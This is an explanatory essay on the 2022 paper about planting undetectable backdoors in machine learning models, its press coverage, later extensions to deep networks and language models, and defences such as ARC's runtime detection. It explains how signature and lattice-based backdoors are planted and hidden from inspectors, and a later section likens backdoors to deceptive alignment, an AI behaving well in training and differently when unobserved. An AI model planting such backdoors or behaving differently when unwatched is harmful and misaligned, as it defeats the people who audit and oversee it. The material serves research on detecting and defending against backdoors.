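# How AI safety researchers received the 2022 undetectable backdoors paper by Shafi Goldwasser and coauthors

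## What did the 2022 paper prove, and how was it reported?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on the rest. In April 2022, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proved that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped put cryptography on a mathematical footing in the 1980s, wrote the paper with Michael P. Kim of Berkeley, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Or Zamir of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiments.

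Their example is a bank that wants a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank outsources the training to a firm called Snoogle, then tests the model on records it had kept aside and finds it accurate, which it probably is. But Snoogle may have arranged for the model to misbehave on inputs so rare that spot checks on ordinary applications will miss them. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling a customer which few bits of the application to change, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

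### What "undetectable" means

The honest training procedure, Train, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that outputs $+1$ or $-1$. Snoogle instead has two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret backdoor key $bk$. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a nearby input $x'$, called a trigger, for which the classifier's output flips, so that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$.

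Nothing so far makes the backdoor hard to find. For that the paper borrows a notion from cryptography, computational indistinguishability. Picture a test $A$ that receives a classifier and outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time, the gap

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key) grows.

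The paper's claim of undetectability covers all efficient detectors, including those nobody has invented yet, provided that some underlying mathematical problem is hard. Earlier researchers tended to call a backdoor undetectable when it got past the detectors of the day, which encouraged the next group to build a better detector.

Undetectability also depends on what a test can access. A black-box undetectable backdoor cannot be detected by any efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs. A white-box undetectable backdoor also cannot be detected by efficient tests that can read all the weights. The paper has one main theorem for each kind of access, and the two theorems cover very different ranges of models.

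### A backdoor for any classifier

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Practically all of cryptography relies on the same assumption. Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function. The signer uses a secret key to sign any message and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many earlier signatures.

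The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. A verification routine runs beside the original classifier and overrides its answer only when the signature is valid. Since only Snoogle can produce valid signatures, nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. A bank therefore can't detect the backdoor by querying the model, whatever queries it chooses, and the measured accuracy stays the same. Snoogle doesn't need the training data, because it can add the routine to a finished classifier. The theorem holds for every training procedure.

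The backdoor is also non-replicable: someone who collects triggers cannot use them to make a new one. (Snoogle's customers, in other words, can't go into business for themselves.)

The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the model. Goldwasser and colleagues write that they "make no effort to hide the signature scheme" from a reader of the model. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Vaikuntanathan, also say that anyone with the weights could look at the embedded verification circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues do sketch how to write the verifier as a shallow neural network that would look less out of place, but they do not prove that it stays hidden. An inspector may find the verifier and still be unable to produce a single input that activates the backdoor. The input also has to be longer than the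 signature, so the theorem suits images or long documents better than the loan example, where a form with five fields leaves little room.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding a backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, but concluded that its guarantee is too weak to give white-box undetectability. The method rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten forms of two programs with the same behaviour. That guarantee doesn't cover a model with a backdoor and a model without one, because they behave differently on triggers. Honest training also doesn't produce obfuscated programs, so the obfuscation itself would be noticeable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a single backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

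### A backdoor in the random numbers

Now suppose the bank lacks only computing power. It tells Snoogle which architecture and which training algorithm to use, and it reads every weight of what comes back. For this case the paper has a much stronger guarantee and a much narrower range of models, chiefly the random Fourier feature networks that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. They have one hidden layer:

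$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a vector of random numbers from the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, $b_i$ is a random offset, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the result of multiplying the matching coordinates of $g_i$ and $x$ and adding the products. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$ and leaves the $g_i$ unchanged.

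Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data and cheats only in drawing the $g_i$. It fixes a secret vector $bk$ and draws them so that every $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ lies very close to a whole number plus a half. To activate the backdoor, add $bk$ to the input. The argument of each cosine then moves by very nearly an odd multiple of $\pi$, and that reverses the cosine's sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+bk\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

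Every term of the sum changes sign, so the sum does too and the classification flips, unless $x$ was almost exactly on the boundary. The flip depends on the half. In the version Choi and Wu wrote down, the inner products fall near whole numbers, so $x$ and $x+bk$ get the same classification. This is a collision between two distant inputs, which is a different attack from the one in the paper.

The bank can't see the tampering in the weights because the tampered vectors look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud from almost any direction. They lie in thin parallel layers only along the secret direction, which is why they are nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". Telling such a cloud from an ordinary one is a form of the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, so an efficient test for the backdoor would solve CLWE. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues had shown in 2021 that CLWE is as hard as finding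 approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the hardness of such problems.

The bank cannot detect the backdoor even if it has the training data, the finished network and the random numbers used in training. A proof that Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data doesn't help either, unless it also covers where the random numbers came from. The change to an input that activates the backdoor is also small. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, it alters about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ can be any fixed positive number, while adversarial examples that arise without tampering (slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong) need a change of roughly $\sqrt d$.

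The key is the backdoor's weak point because a trigger is the original input plus $bk$. Anyone who obtains one trigger and its original input can subtract the input to find $bk$, then flip the output for any input they choose. Later work argued that the CLWE key gives its holder no real advantage at all.

The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. This result depends on a different assumption, that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a hidden direction, involving only a few coordinates, along which random data vary more than they should. Goldwasser and colleagues call the ReLU backdoor "similar" to the Fourier one in the abstract, but they call the result "preliminary" in the body of the published version.

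### Further training, and certificates of robustness

A bank might try to remove a backdoor by training the model a little more. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. The paper proves that every neural network has an equivalent that gradient descent cannot change, whatever measure of error the bank picks. The equivalent network is one layer deeper and larger by only a constant factor. It runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. (The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1.) A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that none of the weights had changed.

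Signature backdoors mostly survive further training, because the verifier never activates on any input the client can produce and so training gets no signal to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the CLWE backdoor can survive further training.

The theorems also limit attempts to certify that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Suppose Train always returned a classifier with none. The backdoored version would have one next to every input, yet no efficient test could tell the two classifiers apart. An efficient certifier that was always correct would be such a test, so none can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to "any conceivable robust learning algorithm", which seems slightly too broad. Their only backdoor for an arbitrary algorithm is the signature backdoor, which rules out certifiers that query the classifier. A certifier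 that reads the weights could detect the signature verifier. The argument does rule out weight-reading certifiers for the random-feature networks, where the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

### From the abstract to the headlines

Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning" and add that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but elsewhere they describe the white-box construction as a proof of concept. The signature theorem applies to "any model", while the CLWE theorem covers the case where the detector has the "complete description of the network". Someone who read only the abstract could easily mistake these for a single result that covers both, and several early readers did.

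The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the abstract and a link without comment on 19 April, in Schneier on Security's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022). Under the post, a reader called Jim asked whether one could degrade the network with random perturbations and quickly retrain it. The persistence theorem doesn't settle that question, since it covers gradient descent and not random damage. Schneier returned to the paper the following February in Schneier on Security's *Putting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2023), where his only comment was "Turns out that securing ML systems is really hard."

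Cory Doctorow, the novelist and blogger, went further the day after Schneier's first post. In Pluralistic's *Undetectable backdoors for machine learning models*, he wrote that the technique works on "any machine learning system at training time", that attackers do it by tampering with the random number generator, and that a full inspection of the data, procedure and model would find nothing. This combines claims from two separate theorems. The claim about "any" system comes from the theorem that uses signatures, while the claims about random numbers and full inspection come from the one about one-hidden-layer networks. Doctorow did warn that he was "totally unqualified" to judge the proofs. A later post on Pluralistic attributes the backdoors to poisoned training data, which neither construction uses.

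The best-known headline, BINUS's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, has the same problem. BINUS, an Indonesian university, was reposting a news report that quoted all four researchers. The report was in circulation by 17 May 2022, when Dataconomy (2022) used the same material. The headline is right about classifiers, however they were trained, if "undetectable" means undetectable by queries. Most people would take it to mean undetectable at all, even by inspecting the model. The paper's theorems support that reading only for random Fourier feature networks and, provisionally, for one-layer ReLU networks, not for every machine-learning algorithm.

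The report's first sentence is less accurate than its headline. It describes the criminal as having "unfettered access" and the power to tamper with the algorithm's data, but the backdoor only changes the output on inputs that the key-holder has prepared. The researchers' remarks are mostly more careful. Kim pointed out that the result does not mean existing systems have backdoors, only that they could. Vaikuntanathan's comment that the backdoors "would be easy to implement" is plausible for the signature version, which needs nothing unusual. But Kim also had "no doubt" that later work would broaden the attacks, which was a forecast rather than a result.

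TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022), which The Next Web (2022) republished a few days later, got the main distinction right by explaining that an engineer who looks closely at the architecture will find the signature mechanism. But it overstated two findings. It warned that white-box backdoors threaten the pre-trained models in public repositories, although the theorem covers a kind of network that people rarely download from them. It also reported a proof that a well-made backdoor survives fine-tuning, without adding that this holds for the signature kind and was an open question for the white-box kind. Zamir drew the broadest conclusion, telling TechTalks that outsourcing the training and using the network exactly as received "can never be secure".

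By September, Zamir's own institute, IAS, had published a more exact account. *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022) says the signature backdoor can be planted in "any model" and the other in "some models". It calls the work "still theoretical" but also refers to an "alarming reality".

The fullest treatment for general readers was Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, published in March 2023. The paper emphasizes decisive negative results, while the article emphasizes that the work covers "relatively simple models" and that its findings "remain primarily of theoretical interest". Both descriptions are defensible. The paper's description fits a client who only tests a delivered model, since the signature theorem shows that such testing cannot reveal the backdoor. Quanta's is more accurate for a client who inspects a deep network,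 because the paper has no theorem about that case.

The outside experts whom Quanta Magazine interviewed praised the paper but did not treat it as an emergency. Ankur Moitra of MIT, who had coauthored a 2021 paper on models that only appear to generalise, found it "very thought-provoking" and hoped it would be a stepping stone to deeper models. Aleksander Mądry, also at MIT, was not surprised by the result, but considered it an elegant justification of intuitions the field had never put on solid ground. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Haifa, enjoyed the irony that CLWE grew out of the study of tasks that machines find hard to learn and was then used to attack machine learning. He also gave the best reason to take the result seriously, which is that most theoretical advances in cryptography eventually matter in practice.

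Zamir did not want the message to be "Don't use machine learning". He said that one can clean a network without knowing whether it is dirty, and compared this to using hand sanitizer. The paper includes one such measure, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. It also discusses verified training as another, and it notes gaps in both. An editor's note under the Quanta Magazine article discloses that Goldwasser directs an institute that receives money from the Simons Foundation, which also funds the magazine, and states that the foundation's funding decisions have no influence on coverage. The article plays down the result's practical reach more than the paper does, so it does not seem tilted in her favour.

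The big open question, according to Quanta Magazine, was whether the result extends to deep networks. A random Fourier feature network keeps its initial random weights, but a modern network adjusts all of its weights in training, which may erase a pattern hidden in them at the start. Mądry said that with many layers it becomes "way, way, way more annoying to actually prove stuff". Zamir suggested adapting a method that is provably undetectable in a simple network to a deep one and testing experimentally whether anyone can detect it, instead of insisting on a proof.

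## Does the result reach deep networks and language models?

The result partly extends to deep networks and language models. By late 2026 researchers had proved versions of the theorem for both, but each proof requires the honest models to have some feature that ordinary ones lack. Researchers have also found a weakness in the 2022 construction that is unrelated to detection.

### Obfuscated networks

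*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general extension of the result. In its setting, a developer trains a network by any method, then obfuscates it before release so that customers can run it but can't copy the design or extract the training data. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the developer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in the resulting network. Whoever holds the key can then choose the output, rather than only flip it, by making a tiny change to each number in the input.

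In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues gave two reasons why obfuscation would not be enough to hide a backdoor, one being that the obfuscation itself would be noticeable. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that honest models contain obfuscated circuits too.

The other reason was that a backdoored model and an honest one behave differently on triggers. The proof handles this with an intermediate program, which is the honest network plus a locked branch, where the lock is a long string of truly random bits. Almost certainly no password fits the lock, so the program behaves exactly like the honest network and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The proof then replaces the random string with one computed from a real password by a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random.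 The branch is now a working backdoor, but an inspector who noticed the change would have broken the generator. Since no efficient test can detect either step, none can tell the backdoored network from the honest one.

This also shows that a backdoor in an obfuscated network can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which the 2022 paper left as an open question. It can be both because the lock can also require a digital signature that is valid for only one input.

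The theorem for language models also assumes that a short message can be hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues don't build a way to do this, though they suggest deliberate typos as an illustration. A prompt with the right hidden message makes the model behave like a second, malicious model. The language-model version loses non-replicability. The least significant digits of an image or a loan application are an obvious place for a signature, but text has no such digits, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave the problem to later work.

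These constructions are far from any model in use. Kalavasis and colleagues call theirs "purely theoretical". Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider the method far from practical and the honest models contrived. The theorem applies to a market in which every reputable developer obfuscates its models. No such market exists, so a customer who found an obfuscated circuit inside a neural network today would have good reason to reject the network, whether or not it had a backdoor.

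### Hiding the trigger without hiding the backdoor

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that no efficient adversary can find a trigger for the resulting backdoors, even with access to all the weights, but that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable.

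A backdoor can easily have one of the two properties without the other. Someone reading the weights might recognise machinery that does not belong in a language model, yet be unable to produce a single prompt that triggers it or to see what the model would then do. The same is true of the 2022 signature backdoor when the inspector can read the weights.

Which property matters depends on what the inspector can do about a suspicion. A buyer who is free to reject the model only needs to notice the backdoor's machinery, but a tester who has to demonstrate bad behaviour before anyone will act will fail, because no efficient search will find an example.

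### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

In Quanta Magazine's account, it was an open question whether a pattern hidden in a deep network's initial random weights could survive training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa avoid this question in their July 2026 paper by never training the layer that holds the pattern.

Their theorem covers feedforward networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a random Gaussian matrix $A$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers. Training leaves $A$ unchanged.
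- The later layers may train freely, as long as together they neither stretch nor squash the differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are.

Engineers already use random projections like the frozen first layer to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The condition on the later layers is more restrictive. It excludes ordinary ReLU units and any later layer that shortens the list of numbers again. A classifier with ten categories has to shorten the list somewhere, so Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network for their demonstration, which turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to compare. The theorem doesn't cover standard language models, because their first layer is trained.

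The backdoor key is a vector $z$, made up of $+1$s and $-1$s, that the first layer maps almost to zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$ and give nearly the same output. Honest models in this class contain such near-collisions too, but if certain lattice problems are hard then no efficient algorithm can find one. The dishonest trainer simply knows where one is.

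This key gives less control than the 2022 key, which let Snoogle's customer turn a refusal into an approval. The holder of this key can alter an application and be sure that the model's answer will hardly change, which doesn't help someone the bank has refused. The key could still do damage in a system that compares images, by making two inputs that should look different come out as a match. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could get stronger control. They also point out that the key can serve a legitimate purpose as proof of who trained the model, because only the trainer can produce such a pair of inputs.

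Two quantities describe how good the backdoor is. One is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling them apart, however much computing power it uses. It is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The other is the strength of the key. Take the smallest output gap between two different inputs that an efficient algorithm can find without the key, and divide it by the largest gap that the key's holder ever gets. A key with strength above one gives its holder something that nobody else has. Here the strength is at least about

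$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances.

If $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the distance is $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$, ignoring the hidden factors. The best possible test, shown honest and backdoored models equally often, would be right 55% of the time. That accuracy is poor, but the 2022 definition requires a negligible advantage, and 0.1 is not negligible. The advantage also doesn't become negligible as the network grows, because $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial.

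Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test with an advantage of this order, which adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest model and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it varies by about 1,400 from one honest model to the next, so the test is nearly useless on a single model. But if a trainer put a backdoor in every model it sold, drawing a fresh first layer each time, someone who averaged the totals over 2,000 of them would see a shortfall of about three standard deviations. "Statistically undetectable" is therefore stronger than the 2022 notion in that unlimited computing power doesn't help the detector, but weaker in that a small advantage remains.

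The bound on the key's strength starts at $2^{n/m}=2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, but other factors reduce it considerably. The term $\sqrt{nm}$ reduces it by a factor of 1,000, and depth reduces it further. The theorem allows leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With the usual slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the bound by a factor of 100. A ten-layer network with otherwise ideal weights keeps a guaranteed strength of roughly $10^7$. Beyond thirteen layers, the bound drops below one and no longer guarantees anything, though the real strength may be higher. Larger inputs restore the guarantee. If $m$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and the depth like $n^{1/4}$, the strength still grows exponentially in $m$.

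Bogdanov and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. Their embedding network for small pictures of clothing reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, so neither half of the theorem guarantees an attacker much. In a separate test on single random layers with 100 inputs, the planted vector gave outputs of around $10^{-10}$, while the best of three other algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But to get outputs that small, they had to plant a vector far better than the theorem allows, and at that point honest and backdoored layers are no longer statistically close. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to tell the two apart, but they don't prove it.

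### How much the 2022 key is worth

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the holder of the CLWE key can flip the classifier's output, but they did not analyse how well someone could do without the key. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, who both work on cryptographic watermarks for language models, noticed that someone without the key can do better than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues report this observation and conclude that the 2022 key has a strength of less than one.

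Some months earlier, in December 2025, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed the 2022 paper in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk to a workshop of the UK's AI Safety Institute. He called the paper important but said that Gunn, Christ and Vafa had recently pointed out "technical issues" with it, and that further work was needed to clarify the situation. He didn't say what the issues were, but he probably meant this criticism, since it involved the same researchers.

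Neither source sets out the attack, and Christ and Gunn may have had a cleverer one in mind, but a rough calculation shows how one could work. In a random Fourier feature network, every cosine depends on $2\pi\langle g_i,x\rangle$, where the entries of $g_i$ are typically about 1 in size. Adding 1 to a single coordinate of the input shifts each cosine's argument by $2\pi$ times a random number of that size. This is enough to scramble all the cosines and make the sign of their weighted sum close to a coin toss. An attacker who tries this on a few coordinates in turn should soon see the classification flip. The official key changes the input more. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) wrote a version with ordinary numerical software, in which a key that touches $d$ coordinates has length $2\sqrt d$.

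None of this touches the proof of undetectability, which is about whether the tampered random numbers look Gaussian. But the two facts together have an awkward consequence. Suppose an efficient attack $A$ reads the weights of a backdoored model $\tilde h$ and finds a small change that flips its output. Anyone can check whether $A$ has succeeded, by running both inputs through the model and measuring the distance between them. So "run $A$ and report a backdoor if it succeeds" is itself an efficient test for backdoors, and by the theorem it must fail. For an honest model $h$, then,

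$$\left|\Pr[A\text{ succeeds on }h]-\Pr[A\text{ succeeds on }\tilde h]\right|$$

is negligible, which means that the attack works just as well on honest models. They were never robust. Snoogle went to the trouble of hiding a key in the bank's network, and any stranger with a copy of the weights could have done as much to a network that Snoogle had trained honestly.

This also weakens the 2022 paper's conclusion about certificates of robustness. Its argument assumes honest classifiers with no adversarial examples. If honest random Fourier feature networks have adversarial examples everywhere, a certifier that rejects every such network is always right. The argument then no longer applies, and the paper loses its main example of a certifier that fails despite reading all the weights.

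The signature backdoor fares better, because nobody without the signing key can activate it. The key's practical value still depends on the original classifier. If ordinary adversarial examples are easy to find, people can fool the classifier without the key.

The criticism comes from people close to the original work. Bogdanov and two colleagues thank Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan for discussions, and their hardness proof relies on an earlier paper that all three wrote with Vaikuntanathan.

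### Image classifiers and the clean reference model

In 2026, two groups turned to image classifiers of the sort that people download. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that their backdoor is undetectable if sparse PCA is hard, but the clean model in their comparison is the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues, who only conjecture that their own method is undetectable, object that honest training would never produce that noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because the noisy copy classifies every input as the original does and any sound detector would have to pass it. They are right about detectors that check only for a backdoor. But a cautious buyer could also refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the theorem does not rule that out.

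### How safe the assumptions are

The criticism of the key does not challenge the hardness of CLWE. Collins and colleagues recount that the original reduction from lattice problems was quantum, meaning that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for those problems, but not an ordinary one. Vafa, now one of the paper's critics, later helped to strengthen the case for the assumption with a simpler reduction from ordinary Learning With Errors, which needs no quantum algorithm. Collins and colleagues also ran statistical tests on their own backdoored networks and found no detectable difference from clean ones. This is some evidence that their code works but little evidence that CLWE is hard, because they tried only a handful of tests and the theorem covers every efficient one.

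The reductions to CLWE start from problems on general lattices, so an algorithm that works only on lattices with special structure would not by itself undermine the assumption.

The case for the hardness of sparse PCA rests instead on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe this problem is intractable when the group is small enough. The resulting guarantee is also weaker. Eggen and colleagues note that in the 2022 result for ReLU networks, a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues has the same limitation.

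## Can a backdoor that cannot be found still be stopped?

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor may still be able to stop people from using one. It could check each incoming application for signs of a trigger, or process every application in a way that makes triggers useless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, developed a theory of checking inputs, and two of the 2022 paper's authors later helped develop defences that don't require detection.

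### From static to runtime detection

Static detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without being given a suspect input, and the 2022 result shows that this is infeasible for some models, even with all the weights. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a different task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. This task, called runtime detection, can be much easier than finding a trigger from scratch. For example, if someone submits a trigger for the 2022 signature backdoor, anyone who has located the verifier in the weights can run it and see that the signature is valid.

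ARC was mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well because it is in training, and differently when it judges that it is not. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's blog post about the paper, compares the model that developers hoped to get to the original function, and the deceptive model to the backdoored one. The trigger is any input with clues that training is over. In both cases, the two behave almost identically on training data and very differently on a few rare inputs. The fault in a deceptive model comes from training rather than from a person who planted it, so ARC treats the training process as if it were an attacker.

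The white-box backdoor in the 2022 paper relies on CLWE, but the post mistakenly attributes it to digital signatures. This error doesn't affect ARC's argument, which depends only on the existence of some white-box undetectable backdoor.

### The game

ARC uses a game to define when a defence succeeds. The game involves a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a certain shape.

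1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from $\mathcal D$, and must say which pair it is.

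For a given $\varepsilon$, the class is defendable to the extent that some method reliably wins this game against every attacker, compared with the half of games that guessing would win.

If attackers could choose the trigger, they would win. They would find two functions that agree on almost every input and use an input where the functions differ as the trigger. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

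The order of play also matters. With functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, an attacker who saw $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random input. The defender would then get a function and an input on which it outputs 0, which is also what an honest pair looks like. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor rather than inserted one. Under ARC's rules, the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing $x^*$, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 there. That means $f^*$ has to output 1 at $x^*$, and the defender can reject any pair in which the function outputs 1 on the input.

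### Defence by retraining

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. It governs how many examples learning needs, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. ARC's Theorem 4.1 says that for a class of VC dimension $d$, the best confidence a defender can reach with unlimited computing time is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

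where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

In the defence used to prove this, the defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect model and trains a new function on them. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, then runs all the new functions on the suspect input and takes the majority output. If that differs from the suspect model's output, the defender calls the input a trigger.

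The samples have to be small enough that each has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. Most of the new functions are then trained only on labels that the original would also have given. Larger samples would make the new functions more accurate but also more likely to reproduce the backdoor.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. The samples then contain about 200,000 inputs, and the bound on the defender's failure rate is about

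$$\frac{3\times 1{,}000}{200{,}000}=1.5\%,$$

plus a term that shrinks as the number of votes grows and is below 0.01% with 2,000 votes. If $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, the samples shrink to about 200 inputs and the same formula gives a failure rate of 1,500%, which says nothing. No cleverer defence would help, because the other half of the proof gives the attacker a strategy that holds any defender to $1-\tfrac12\times 999\times 10^{-3}$, or 50.05%.

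The paper's appendix describes an alternative with an almost equally good guarantee, which is to pick one function at random from those near the suspect model, favouring the closest. ARC considers this approach more promising for real backdoors, partly because it might not require training anything from scratch.

### When the defender has to be quick

The retraining defence behind Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time, but it can be made efficient if the class of functions is efficiently learnable, meaning that some algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples in polynomial time. The defender can then retrain with that algorithm.

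However, some classes of functions can be defended against backdoors even though they can't be learned. ARC's example is a collection of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't use them to plant a backdoor because no two are close enough to serve as $f$ and $f^*$. The proof gives every program access to a shared random function, which real programs don't have, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work.

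For richer classes, efficient defence can fail. Theorem 5.5 in the November 2024 version of the paper (Theorem 5.2 in the blog post) shows that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits are about as expressive as neural networks.

In the proof, the original circuit computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored circuit contains a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at $x^*$, and a stored wrong answer for $x^*$. A defender would need to know the right answer for $x^*$ to catch the trigger. The punctured key doesn't reveal that answer, and the obfuscation hides that the key is punctured.

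The two circuits differ on a single input out of $2^n$, where $n$ is the input's length in bits. By Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in $n$. But an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than a coin toss.

That attacker chooses the circuit directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training installs a trigger rule this way, the model has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to learn it. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko could both install and reconstruct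 a rule that depended on one secret position in the input. When the rule was built on a hard cryptographic problem, installation and reconstruction both did no better than chance.

Kaneko's defender needs many labelled triggers, though, and a careful attacker will make those scarce. The theorem also doesn't cover deceptive alignment, where the training data may contain no examples of the bad behaviour.

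### Reading the mechanism

Retraining uses only the suspect model's answers. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence based on how the model reaches an answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The defender follows the suspect input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep. This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no samples, though the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

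It works because a random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. If $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on $x^*$, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. For those inputs to have total probability at most $\varepsilon$, the two depths must add up to at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

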